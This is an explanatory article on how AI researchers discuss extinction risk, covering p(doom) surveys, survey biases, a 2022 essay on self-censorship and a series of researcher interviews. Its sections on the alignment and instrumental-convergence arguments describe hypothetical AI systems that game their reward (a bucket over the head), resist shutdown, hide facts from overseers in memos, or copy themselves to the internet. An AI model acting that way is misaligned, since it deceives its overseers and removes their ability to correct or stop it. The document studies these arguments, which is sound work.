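# How AI researchers talk about AI risk and about disagreement in their field

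## Terms, arguments and what each kind of evidence can show

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm. Some people use the phrase to mean human extinction. Others mean a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, deliberate misuse by criminals or governments, or everyday harms such as misinformation. As early as 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprint that result beside their own poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

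Researchers still disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable. A person's estimate of this probability is informally called their p(doom). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that in 2023, researchers who had published AI papers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, whose estimate is effectively zero. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) notes that people on every side of the debate have criticised the term p(doom) as subjective, alarmist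 and unscientific.

AI researchers disagree widely about whether their own work could end in catastrophe, yet many seldom discuss the question. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* complains that good conversations about AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) spread through machine learning "weirdly slowly". It adds that the field's inaction does not seem to rest on a confident belief that all will go well. This is one observer's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the puzzle fairly.

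### Who counts as a researcher

The largest surveys go to people who have published at the main AI conferences. Many are students, and many work on narrow technical problems with no obvious bearing on extinction. Company staff may see systems before the public does, but they often own shares in their employers and are bound by confidentiality agreements. Safety specialists, who work on reducing AI risk, know the arguments best, but most chose the job because they already found those arguments persuasive. Some studies also recruit superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting contests. They do not need to know any machine learning.

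The choice of whom to survey can change the result considerably. Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking them to assume that machines able to do most human professions would one day exist. The average probability of an "existential catastrophe" was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the hundred most-cited AI authors, and 6% among members of a Greek professional association. These groups are small (the Greek one supplied 26 answers), so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the gap between the conference-goers and the technical researchers is harder to dismiss.

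Definitions of AGI also vary. Field asked respondents to imagine AI that beats the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, a far higher standard than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) deliberately left AGI undefined in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* and told respondents to use whichever definition they thought the community should adopt.

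### The two arguments

Most of the studies present participants with one or both of two arguments. The first concerns the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a measurable stand-in, and the system learns to produce that instead. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells the case of an agent that programmers rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The most common objection is that this is an ordinary bug, of the kind developers find in testing and fix. Thorstad adds that the vivid examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models have a fair grasp of what people mean. For example, when GPT-4o was given the sole aim of curing cancer as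 fast as possible, it rejected the suggestion of infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. Defenders of the argument reply that a system can understand what people want without wanting it, and that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them from its testers. Thorstad grants that some faults will escape detection, but sees no good argument that they would become catastrophic.

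Instrumental convergence is the argument that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats the standard example, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot built only to bring coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down, although nobody gave it a wish to survive, and the same reasoning extends to money, information and computing power. Working researchers usually object that nobody would design the objective that way, or that people would monitor the system and remain able to switch it off. Thorstad raises a more fundamental objection, that showing power would be useful to an AI system does not show that the system would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but Thorstad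 would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument but also finds limits. In Tarsney's mathematical model, power is useful for most goals, but in many situations nobody could say which option gives an agent more power without already knowing what the agent wants. The argument predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. Much of the dispute then depends on what else such a system would care about, which is the alignment problem.

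### Three sources of silence

A researcher who says little or nothing about AI risk may have no view on it, may have a view and not voice it, or may voice a softened version. An outside observer may be unable to tell which is the case.

Suppose a reporter searches the recording of a panel on language models and finds no mention of extinction. The computer-vision researcher on the panel has barely thought about the risk. The robotics professor puts the chance at 20% but didn't say so because members of a grant committee were in the audience. The company engineer also puts it at 20%, but told the audience only that the field "should take robustness seriously". The reporter can't learn about these differences from the recording, but they affect how each panelist would respond to a change of circumstances. An hour spent explaining the alignment problem might give the vision researcher an opinion,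 but it wouldn't help the professor, who already knows the argument and needs a safer place to speak.

Michael and colleagues built part of this distinction into their questionnaire. Respondents who would not agree or disagree with a statement could tick "insufficiently informed on the issue", "question is ill-posed" or "prefer not to say", so ignorance was recorded separately from reticence. Fewer than a fifth of respondents used these boxes on any question. The questionnaire could not show whether respondents softened their answers, because "weakly agree" may be an exact report of a mild opinion or a cautious report of a strong one.

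The professor is self-censoring, which means holding a view and choosing not to state it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records one motive under the heading "Keep it Quiet", the fear that talk of AI risk may endanger research funding, invite government regulation or bring on another AI "winter", a collapse in money and interest. It also suggests that many researchers associate the subject with the *Terminator* films and are put off by it. A sceptic in a laboratory full of worried colleagues also has reasons to keep quiet. In either case the researcher's public view, given under their own name to an audience, differs from their private view, given anonymously or to colleagues.

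Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what the others think. Self-censorship can cause it, because people who stay silent give the others no evidence of their views. *Views on AI aren't binary* describes the result as a community where everyone is afraid to speak and believes that nobody else disagrees. It recommends that people say so openly when they agree with the opposing camp. But members can also misjudge each other when nobody is afraid, for instance when a few enthusiasts write most of the posts.

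Detecting pluralistic ignorance requires asking people for their own opinion and for a guess at everyone else's. Michael and colleagues did this in May and June 2022 with 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The largest error was about whether scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought so, but only 17% did. They guessed well on AGI, which 58% thought should be a significant priority for the field, close to what respondents had predicted. So a research community can badly misjudge its own opinions, but this survey gives little evidence that NLP researchers did so on AGI.

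### What each setting brings out

An anonymous survey can reach thousands of people and removes most of their reasons for hiding an opinion, so it is the best tool for finding views that people hold but do not voice. It is poor at finding people with no view, because someone who has never considered the question can still type 5% and be counted as having an opinion. Surveys also collect numbers without the reasoning behind them, and respondents may be picturing quite different events. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in one. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction and were unclear about what the AI could do or when.

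In confidential interviews, interviewers can ask researchers why they hold a view, and a good interviewer will notice whether someone is thinking the question through for the first time or choosing words carefully. Interviews also reach unpublished opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with safety specialists, because many ideas in that field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs. But interview samples are usually small, and people may soften their answers out of politeness or because the interviewer knows who they are. An interviewer who explains an argument before asking about it may also record an opinion that the person formed only during the interview.

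On podcasts, researchers explain their public views at length and are sometimes challenged. But hosts choose guests who have something to say, so people with no view rarely appear, and a guest's employer can listen too. Numbers given in conversation may also come without the conditions needed to compare them. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an interview in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% with no time limit. The same note reports a figure of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming that governments do not regulate and developers do not agree to slow down. These figures don't show that Williams is more worried than Irving, because Williams's figure assumes that nobody acts and Irving's may not.

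Signing a statement takes some nerve, but a signature shows little more than a researcher's willingness to be seen holding a position. The best-known example is a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Researchers can sincerely sign it whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 60%. A missing name is even harder to interpret, since the researcher may disagree, may dislike petitions, or may never have received the text.

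The most direct evidence of softening would come from comparing the same person's answers in private and in public. Comparing anonymous survey respondents with podcast guests gives weaker evidence, because they are mostly different people.

### Reading the numbers

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 84%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, mostly because of the one high answer. The 1,321 researchers in Kauk's comparison show the same pattern, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the better guide to the typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how high the worried minority's estimates are. Medians and means can also differ for dates. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines able to carry out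 most professions. The median was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none before 2012. Both figures leave out respondents who ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom's catastrophe figures quoted earlier are means, so comparing them with another survey's median would be wrong.

Non-response bias is distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. If many sceptics did the same, the published results would make the field look more worried than it is. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show whether this had happened. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group that runs the largest series of these surveys,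 separates people who skip a question from people who never take the survey. Skipped questions are easy to count. To reduce bias from non-participants, the group pays respondents and keeps its invitation vague, describing the topic in 2023 as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those invited took part. A low response rate allows for more bias but does not prove it, since a small group can still be representative.

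*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection might affect a result. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend gave a median of about 50% in answer to nearly the same question that had drawn 5% from conference authors. Self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the organisers had also altered the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

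A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question rather than its content. For example, researchers can ask in what year the chance of some achievement will reach 50%, or how likely the achievement is by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both questions, but respondents may not, so AI Impacts randomly assigns people different wordings and compares the results.

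Asking about a disaster smaller than human extinction changes the content of the question, so a different answer is not a framing effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds and gave more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as examples of a catastrophic outcome. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 listed risks a more than 10% chance of such a catastrophe within five years. An expert could give those estimates and still put the chance of extinction close to zero.

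## Why researchers avoid the subject: a 2022 explanation and a test of it

Rob Bensinger's 2022 post *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* tried to explain why researchers who worry about AGI rarely tell their colleagues. It is an interested party's argument, with no interviews and no count of silent researchers. Bensinger had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, and wanted the field to discuss that danger far more. Replying to a reader, Bensinger called the failure of existing warnings to sink in "the largest mistake humanity has ever made". But the post names specific motives, which can be tested against other evidence.

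The post grew out of an argument on Twitter. Kerry Vaughan had accused the groups trying to build AGI of knowing the risks and recklessly endangering the world anyway, and Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and podcast host, asked what others thought of the charge. Michael Page replied that Vaughan was wrong and that people in the field mostly weren't aware of the risks, because nobody had laid out the case clearly. Oliver Habryka doubted this and suspected that people resist the idea that their job does harm. Bensinger thought both had missed the main obstacle, which was that researchers were nervous about whether it was acceptable to say their private thoughts aloud.

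### Three reasons for silence

According to Bensinger, an engineer who reads about the alignment problem and becomes worried will usually keep fairly quiet about it at work, so colleagues never learn that someone they respect has changed their mind. Bensinger also thinks that many researchers have never heard the risk argument in any detail. If both claims are right, self-censorship by some researchers helps to explain why others have no view at all.

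Bensinger's first reason for the engineer's silence is that AGI sounds odd, and nobody wants to look like a crank from outside the field. The second is that colleagues may take the worry as an attack on the field or an attempt to lower its standing, since researchers look careless if their work could end in disaster. The third is that scientists have no custom of thinking this way. Few of them forecast technology decades ahead or hold back a result because of its long-term effects on society. People looking for a precedent usually cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on limits for recombinant DNA experiments, and Bensinger thinks they keep citing it because it was so unusual.

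One reader offered a better precedent, the case of He Jiankui, a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos and went to prison for three years. Other scientists had strong norms against such work and condemned it. The case shows that a scientific field can police itself on ethical grounds, but the condemnation came after the experiment, and Bensinger's point was mainly about scientists acting before their field has caused a disaster.

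The best support for the first two reasons comes from another reader, who had worked in the AI lab of a large American technology company and recalled that raising AGI safety there was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, because it was a deep question and they had other work to do. They also found it rude, because it implied that work they cared about was harmful for reasons they had never considered their responsibility. Raising it also marked the speaker as part of an unpopular online crowd. This is one person's memory of one lab, and the group wasn't working on anything close to AGI. Bensinger might not welcome the reader's conclusion that most engineers take up an ethical problem when their community rewards them for it, as happened with fairness in machine learning, and that good arguments have little influence.

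Bensinger's remedy was for people to say very bluntly what they think. The post quotes a passage about 2014, when a careful essay by physicist Stephen Hawking apparently changed little, while Elon Musk set off a public debate by tweeting about *Superintelligence*, a book by philosopher Nick Bostrom, and remarking that AI was like "summoning the demon". A reader objected that Musk was reacting to a sober book from a university press, so the episode could equally show that being respectable works. Bensinger conceded that the book's success was some evidence against the blunt approach, but added that its contents were very strange despite the academic tone. This one episode can't establish whether bluntness or respectability made the difference.

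### Sounding important and sounding respectable

Researchers want their work to seem important, which gives them a reason to talk AI up, but they also want to seem serious, which gives them a reason to talk it down. If a professor applying for a grant to study language models predicts that machines will one day run all of science, the reviewers might see this as fantasy, but if the professor predicts that language models will never amount to much, the reviewers have no reason to fund the work. Bensinger believes that careful wording can't solve this problem, because any concrete and accurate account of where AI is going will sound like science fiction.

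In a comment on the argument, Simone Sturniolo suggested that the respectable opinion was that AI would never be very clever, since it still made silly mistakes. Bensinger replied that this view was normal among the general public but awkward for researchers, because it makes their work sound dull and because people who have spent years in machine learning find it hard to say seriously.

So researchers look for some third kind of answer, and Bensinger lists seven. A student at a seminar might ask what will happen once AI is better than people at AI research. Each invented reply below illustrates an item on the list.

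1. *Keeping quiet and looking elsewhere.* "Interesting. Any questions about the results?"
2. *Arguing about words.* "'AGI' is the wrong label", followed by twenty minutes on the meaning of "general".
3. *Staying vague.* "AI will help us cure cancer", with nothing about how it would do so or what else such a system could do.
4. *Putting it off.* "That will matter someday", with no year and no probability.
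5. *Promising a slow change.* "It will come in gradually, over many years. This isn't a film."
6. *Declining the job.* "I'm a scientist. I don't do the future."
7. *Calling the question improper.* "It would be irresponsible to speculate."

The third answer, curing cancer, shows the tension most clearly. It makes AI sound important, and the speaker still sounds sensible because doctors are already trying to do it. The fifth answer has the most substance. Bensinger compares it to *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about family life in a comfortable future. In this view, AI takes 50 to 250 years to reach the human level and about as long again to go far beyond it. Bensinger considers this absurd and says that most people who believe it never argue for it, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. When a reader asked why it was absurd, others answered that human-level AI could do AI research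 and so speed up its own improvement.

That answer is an argument about timing, and a researcher who rejects it isn't avoiding the subject. Most of the replies on the list can also be sincere. A person may think that "AGI" is a muddled term, that change will be slow, or that forecasting is someone else's job. Bensinger is probably right that some researchers use these replies to escape an awkward moment, but nobody can tell from the reply alone which researchers do. The list also leaves a sceptic few ways to answer without seeming evasive. One is to give a date for AGI, with reasons, and take questions about it.

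### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

Habryka attributed the avoidance to money, citing an old saying that people struggle to understand whatever their salary requires them not to understand, and added that better arguments alone would rarely overcome this. Bensinger thought money explained only a small part of the avoidance, because researchers could talk about AGI far more than they did without coming close to resigning, and many had other good job offers or cared about things besides pay. This reply is more convincing for students and professors than for senior employees with shares in an AI company.

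In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers by Michael and colleagues, 82% of academics agreed that private firms had too much influence on the field, against 58% of respondents in industry. This hints that employment and opinion go together, but the salary need not have caused the opinion, since people who dislike corporate influence may avoid corporate jobs. The pattern also doesn't clearly extend to AI risk. None of the ten strongest links that Michael and colleagues found between respondents' backgrounds and opinions connects working in industry with views on an AI catastrophe.

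Page said researchers avoided the subject because the case for the risks had never been made clearly, and that an argument that everyone will die should have to meet a high standard of proof. Bensinger answered that a great many introductions already existed, written for every kind of reader. On the standard of proof, Bensinger said that people building a machine shouldn't believe in a danger on weaker evidence just because the danger is large, but should be quicker to investigate it.

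Several readers sided with Page. One had read most of the introductions that Bensinger recommended and found many of them old, very long or too vague to evaluate, with unsupported assumptions. Another thought the arguments themselves were not very strong, and that they seemed widely accepted in Bensinger's circle because the people they convinced were the ones who stayed to discuss them. This reader wanted a case that started from existing computer systems instead of thought experiments, and wondered what share of randomly chosen machine-learning researchers would find the introductions persuasive. Bensinger's list shows that people had written the arguments down, but it doesn't show how many researchers they would persuade, and Page's complaint was about how well they were written.

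A reader with experience at a big technology company offered a third explanation. The reader said researchers there were so busy with everyday technical problems that they had neither time nor incentive to form ideas about the distant future. Getting a model to do anything useful was hard enough that they couldn't imagine one improving itself. To them, "AI safety" meant that a model performed as well in use as it had during development. The reader had also noticed that colleagues between 25 and 35 cared more about the consequences of their work than older ones did, but admitted having little data. If this reader is right, most of the silence comes from researchers having no views on the subject rather than hiding them.

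A sceptic could go further and defend the silence as good scientific practice, on the grounds that a researcher who declines to guess is being honest about the limits of the evidence. Researchers have promised human-level machines before, and the field lost funding and credibility when they failed to deliver. Another reader of Bensinger's post quoted an essay that traces the reluctance to discuss AGI to this history and compares AGI to nuclear fusion, which also has a long record of broken promises. Bensinger objected that this caution goes too far, because in Bensinger's experience people treated even a reasoned argument that AGI was more than a century away as irresponsible speculation. If that is accurate, the reaction looks more like a taboo than a standard of evidence, but Bensinger cites no particular case.

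An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. The organisers would randomly assign several hundred researchers to answer either anonymously or under their own names. Separately, they would randomly choose who first spends an hour with a clear introduction to the risk arguments. If Bensinger is right, the anonymous group will report more worry than the named group. If Page is right, the introduction will change minds in both groups; if the arguments are weak, it will change few. If most researchers have never thought about the matter, many of those who didn't get the introduction will give a different answer when asked again a month later.

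Habryka's explanation would need a different test, because people who have talked themselves out of a worry will deny it anonymously too. The organisers could follow researchers who leave AI companies for unrelated work and see whether their opinions change once their pay no longer depends on AI. To test the sceptic's defence, the organisers could ask the same people to forecast benefits and harms equally far in the future. Researchers who refuse to forecast either are applying a consistent standard, unlike those who predict cures for cancer but call a question about disaster unscientific.

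### What language researchers guessed about one another

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but Michael and colleagues tested something close to one part of Bensinger's account in the same year. If many researchers hide their worry about AI, their colleagues should underestimate how common it is. In their survey, respondents guessed their colleagues' views on 32 statements about the field.

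The 327 respondents whose answers counted had each co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years in the main outlets of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. About 6,300 people met that requirement, so the sample covers roughly 5% of them. Many of the others may never have seen the invitation. The team advertised through a mailing list, social media, personal emails and stickers at a conference, and gave $10 to charity for each respondent. Twitter was the most common way respondents heard of the survey. Of the respondents, 58% came from the United States and 3% from China, compared with 35% and 9% of ACL members. Nearly three quarters worked in universities. These are serious biases, but interest in AI risk was less likely to affect who responded than in a survey devoted to that subject, because only one of the six groups of statements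 dealt with AGI and major risks.

The statement closest to AI risk was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority (53%). It is hard to say what they all had in mind. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the survey's organisers, says some pictured an AI system failing in unfamiliar conditions and setting off a weapons launch, which has little to do with a machine seeking power. A reader of the summary pointed out that "plausible" could mean a 1% chance or just that the event wasn't impossible. Some respondents would have agreed if the statement had described a smaller disaster. Others rejected the idea that AI makes decisions, because people choose its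 data, its design and where to use it.

Respondents could also agree with the statement without being pessimistic. Of all respondents, 23% thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that their field would do more good than harm. They may have thought the catastrophe was unlikely, or that the benefits would outweigh it.

The table compares respondents' average guess with the actual share who agreed. It covers the four statements on AGI and major risks and five others with especially large gaps. The statements are shortened, and a plus sign means respondents guessed too low.

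| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% | −1 |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | +16 |
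| Scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% | −30 |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% | +29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) | 65% | 88% | +23 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% | −22 |
| Most published work is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% | +19 |

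On the statement about neighbouring sciences, such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science, 82% of respondents agreed, but their average guess of the level of agreement was 53%, a gap of 29 points. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the middle of its band. Only 11% of respondents chose the correct band, 80–100%.

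Part of that gap might come from the sample, because the survey had too many academics, and they liked the idea more than people in industry did. But even in industry 68% agreed, about 15 points more than the guess. So NLP researchers did underestimate their colleagues' interest in other sciences. Michael and colleagues wondered why so little of this work existed if so many people wanted it, and suggested that perhaps few researchers knew how to get results from it.

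The largest gaps concern research methods, scientific standards and ethics. On the two statements about AGI and the one about catastrophe, the average guess was within two points of the actual figure. About a third of these researchers thought a catastrophe plausible, and their average guess was also about a third. This counts against the idea that the field as a whole was more worried about AI than it realised.

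The result for the automation statement needs no special explanation, though it may look like an exception. Respondents underestimated by 16 points how many colleagues expected enormous social change, as they might if researchers played down AI's effects to sound respectable. But people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and this alone makes guesses about popular views too low. Guesses about two equally popular but unrelated views were off by about as much: 74% agreed that ethics and scientific progress can conflict, while the average guess was 59%, and 72% agreed that the field focuses too much on scale, while the average guess was 58%. The automation statement was also about economic upheaval, which many people would welcome.

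The result on dubious research supports Bensinger's explanation slightly more. Respondents guessed that 48% would agree that most work in their field was of dubious value, but 67% did. Their guess was closer, at 60%, for another statement with which 67% agreed, that models trained on images as well as text could in some sense understand language. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who doubt the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public. That would fit Bensinger's second reason, the fear of seeming to attack the field, although the criticism here had nothing to do with AI risk. However, respondents also thought their colleagues were more negative about the field's past effect on the world than they were, guessing that 73% would consider it good when 89% did.

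An average guess can also be accurate when many individual guesses are not. If half of the respondents had guessed 10% on the catastrophe statement and the other half 64%, the average would have been 37%. Across the whole survey, guesses were off by about 20 points on average, and Michael and colleagues note in the fuller 2022 version of their paper that the respondents who felt completely confident had the largest average error. On government regulation, the average guess of 35% was fairly close to the 41% who agreed, yet 31% of respondents chose the lowest band. A worried researcher could therefore feel almost alone even when the average guess was accurate.

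Bensinger's account could hold even if researchers judge their colleagues' views correctly. A researcher may know that a third of the field shares a worry and still keep quiet in front of a journalist or a grant committee. Michael and colleagues did not ask what respondents were willing to say aloud, so their results weaken one possible cause of silence, the mistaken belief that nobody else is worried, but do not test another, the fear of looking foolish. The survey also gives little support to the explanation that researchers are too busy to have a view. Respondents ticked "insufficiently informed" most often for statements about future funding and about whether certain research programmes were on the wrong track, not for those about AGI. But many probably answered quickly, and Michael and colleagues suspect that some replaced a hard question with an easier one, such as whether AI would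 make the world strange fairly soon.

### Later surveys with guesses

The survey took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT. In the 2023 version of their paper, Michael and colleagues already wondered how far GPT-4 had changed opinions on AGI. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), a survey about what researchers mean by intelligence, lists the original among earlier work and mentions no repeat of it.

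A few other surveys have asked experts to guess one another's answers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one appears, and how they thought their peers would answer. Experts in AI research and policy expected their peers to give a median of 53.9%, and the actual median was 57.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. They guessed their peers' answers fairly well, but the question was about public belief in digital minds, not the danger of AI.

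Safety specialists misjudge one another too. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents generally saw no conflict between making AI more capable and making it safe, but they predicted that their community would see one. They also overestimated how highly their colleagues valued intelligence compared with skills such as collaboration.

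There is little beyond anecdote about how well people predict researchers' estimates of the risk itself. One reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of people working on AI safety, had expected substantially lower estimates than the respondents gave. The survey's organiser had erred in the other direction. He claimed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently ruin much of the future's value. In the survey, 11 of 19 such researchers answered a similar question with a figure above 10%.

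## Ninety-seven private interviews with researchers, 2022

Michael and colleagues could only guess why their respondents answered as they did. Shortly before their survey, in February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, asked 97 AI researchers for their reasons in video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended, and were mostly senior people who had thought about the alignment problem far more than the rest.

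Gates paid the participants. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI and colleagues' attitudes, but not AI safety, so that interest in that subject would not affect who replied. Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5%, about a third of what AI Impacts achieved in 2023, and thought those who replied were disproportionately friendly, sociable people who had time, liked talking about their work or wanted the money. About 90% of participants were men, and the median age was about 30. They included 38 PhD students but only three full professors.

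Gates did not at first plan to publish 86 of the interview transcripts and asked those participants for permission only months later, so they had no public audience in mind when they spoke. But they were not anonymous to Gates, who knew their names and could see their faces.

### One conversation from start to finish

*Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* is an anonymised transcript of a conversation with a computational neuroscientist, and it follows Gates's script closely. Gates asked first about the researcher's own field, then about the greatest benefits and risks of AI. The neuroscientist hoped AI would help explain the brain, and worried about government surveillance and automated military targeting.

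Next, Gates asked what the world would look like in 50 years or more. "I always have trouble speculating with things like this," the neuroscientist replied, before predicting "the same news with a different veneer". The neuroscientist thought society might collapse, but that climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was a more likely cause than AI. Other participants found the question just as hard. Gates (2022) reported in a talk at Stanford that June that most of them had never thought that far ahead.

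Gates then turned to AGI, briefly describing the ten years of progress that had led to GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and do a little programming. Gates asked whether, if money, talent and better hardware kept arriving, there would ever be an AI able to work as a scientist or a chief executive, and when. The neuroscientist guessed more than 50 years and would not be more exact. The neuroscientist agreed that progress was fast, but said that "every saturating function looks like an exponential at the beginning", meaning that growth that later levels off can look explosive at first. The neuroscientist also thought that researchers had little idea how their own systems worked and would get stuck when simple improvements ran out.

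To illustrate the alignment problem, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without running out of money or exploiting anyone. Gates then presented the argument that very clever systems won't do quite what their designers meant, and that this is dangerous. The neuroscientist said, "Oh, I completely agree," but doubted that a society or even a single company could settle on what it wanted.

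The next question was about instrumental convergence. The AI chief executive has to send people a one-page memo before carrying out any big plan. It notices that they shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves those facts out to keep running. The neuroscientist thought this depended on the goal, and found it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would tell such a machine to maximise profit instead of happiness. But even a better goal could go wrong in many ways, because simple goals have strange consequences in large, complicated systems.

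Gates then asked whether the neuroscientist had heard of AI safety (yes) and AI alignment ("No, I don't know what that is"). Gates explained the term, added that some people see an existential risk, and asked what it would take for the neuroscientist to work on preventing it. The neuroscientist said it would take evidence that the field was heading for disaster within a few years, or that computational neuroscience was contributing to the problem. "You don't have to convince me too much," the neuroscientist said, but "I have my own interests and priorities", and long-term risk was "something to get to eventually". Gates admitted to not doing technical safety research either.

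### An interviewer with a case to make

Gates was not neutral. In the Stanford talk, Gates spoke of "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI". The personal web page *Vael Gates* describes Gates's work as "field-building", which means helping the AI safety community grow. When the neuroscientist asked at the end what the interview was for, Gates mentioned being part of the alignment community.

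Gates also argued back. When participants said that people could simply switch a dangerous system off, Gates replied that a clever system would foresee this and might copy itself to the internet. When the neuroscientist doubted that bigger models would lead to AGI, Gates brought up the surprising results from OpenAI and DeepMind. So participants may have formed some of the opinions in these transcripts during the interviews themselves.

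Participants may also have wanted to please Gates, the interviewer. The neuroscientist asked "is that a good answer?" after answering the question about the future, and "Is that correct?" after trying to define AI safety. Gates replied to the first with "I'm looking for your answer", but later praised the remark about profit and happiness with "wow, ahead of the game there". A participant who hears such praise learns which opinions the interviewer likes. Still, the wish to please can't have been very strong, because more than half of the participants told Gates at some point that the alignment argument was wrong.

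### Two answers in one conversation

One member of Gates's team read the transcripts and labelled most of the answers, with some help and corrections from Gates, who did not check all the labels. Neither worked blind, so what a person had said earlier could affect the label given to a later remark. The table counts a person under each answer they gave at any point, so the same person can appear under both "yes" and "no".

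| Question | Yes at some point | No at some point | Never yes | No recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI ever come? | 73 | 30 | 23 | 1 |
| Is the alignment argument valid? | 55 | 58 | 40 | 2 |
| Is the instrumental convergence argument valid? | 55 | 51 | 36 | 6 |

Of the 95 people with a recorded answer on the alignment argument, 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both within an hour. The headline figure of 55 includes all of them because the team counted anyone who ever accepted the argument as accepting it. At most 37 people accepted it without also rejecting it at some point.

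The overlap shows that many researchers did not arrive with a settled opinion and defend it. Some probably changed their minds as Gates answered their objections, or as they thought of new ones. Others may have accepted only one of the argument's two claims, that AI systems will miss their designers' intentions and that this is dangerous. For AGI, there is some evidence of which way people moved. Nine of the 30 people who said it would never come also estimated when it might. The team checked four of these transcripts, and in all four people gave the estimate after they had said never.

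Researchers could call the alignment argument valid without being very worried. The neuroscientist "completely" agreed with it but considered three other disasters more likely than one caused by AI. The script did not ask for a probability of extinction, so nobody can convert these answers into p(doom) estimates to compare with those from surveys.

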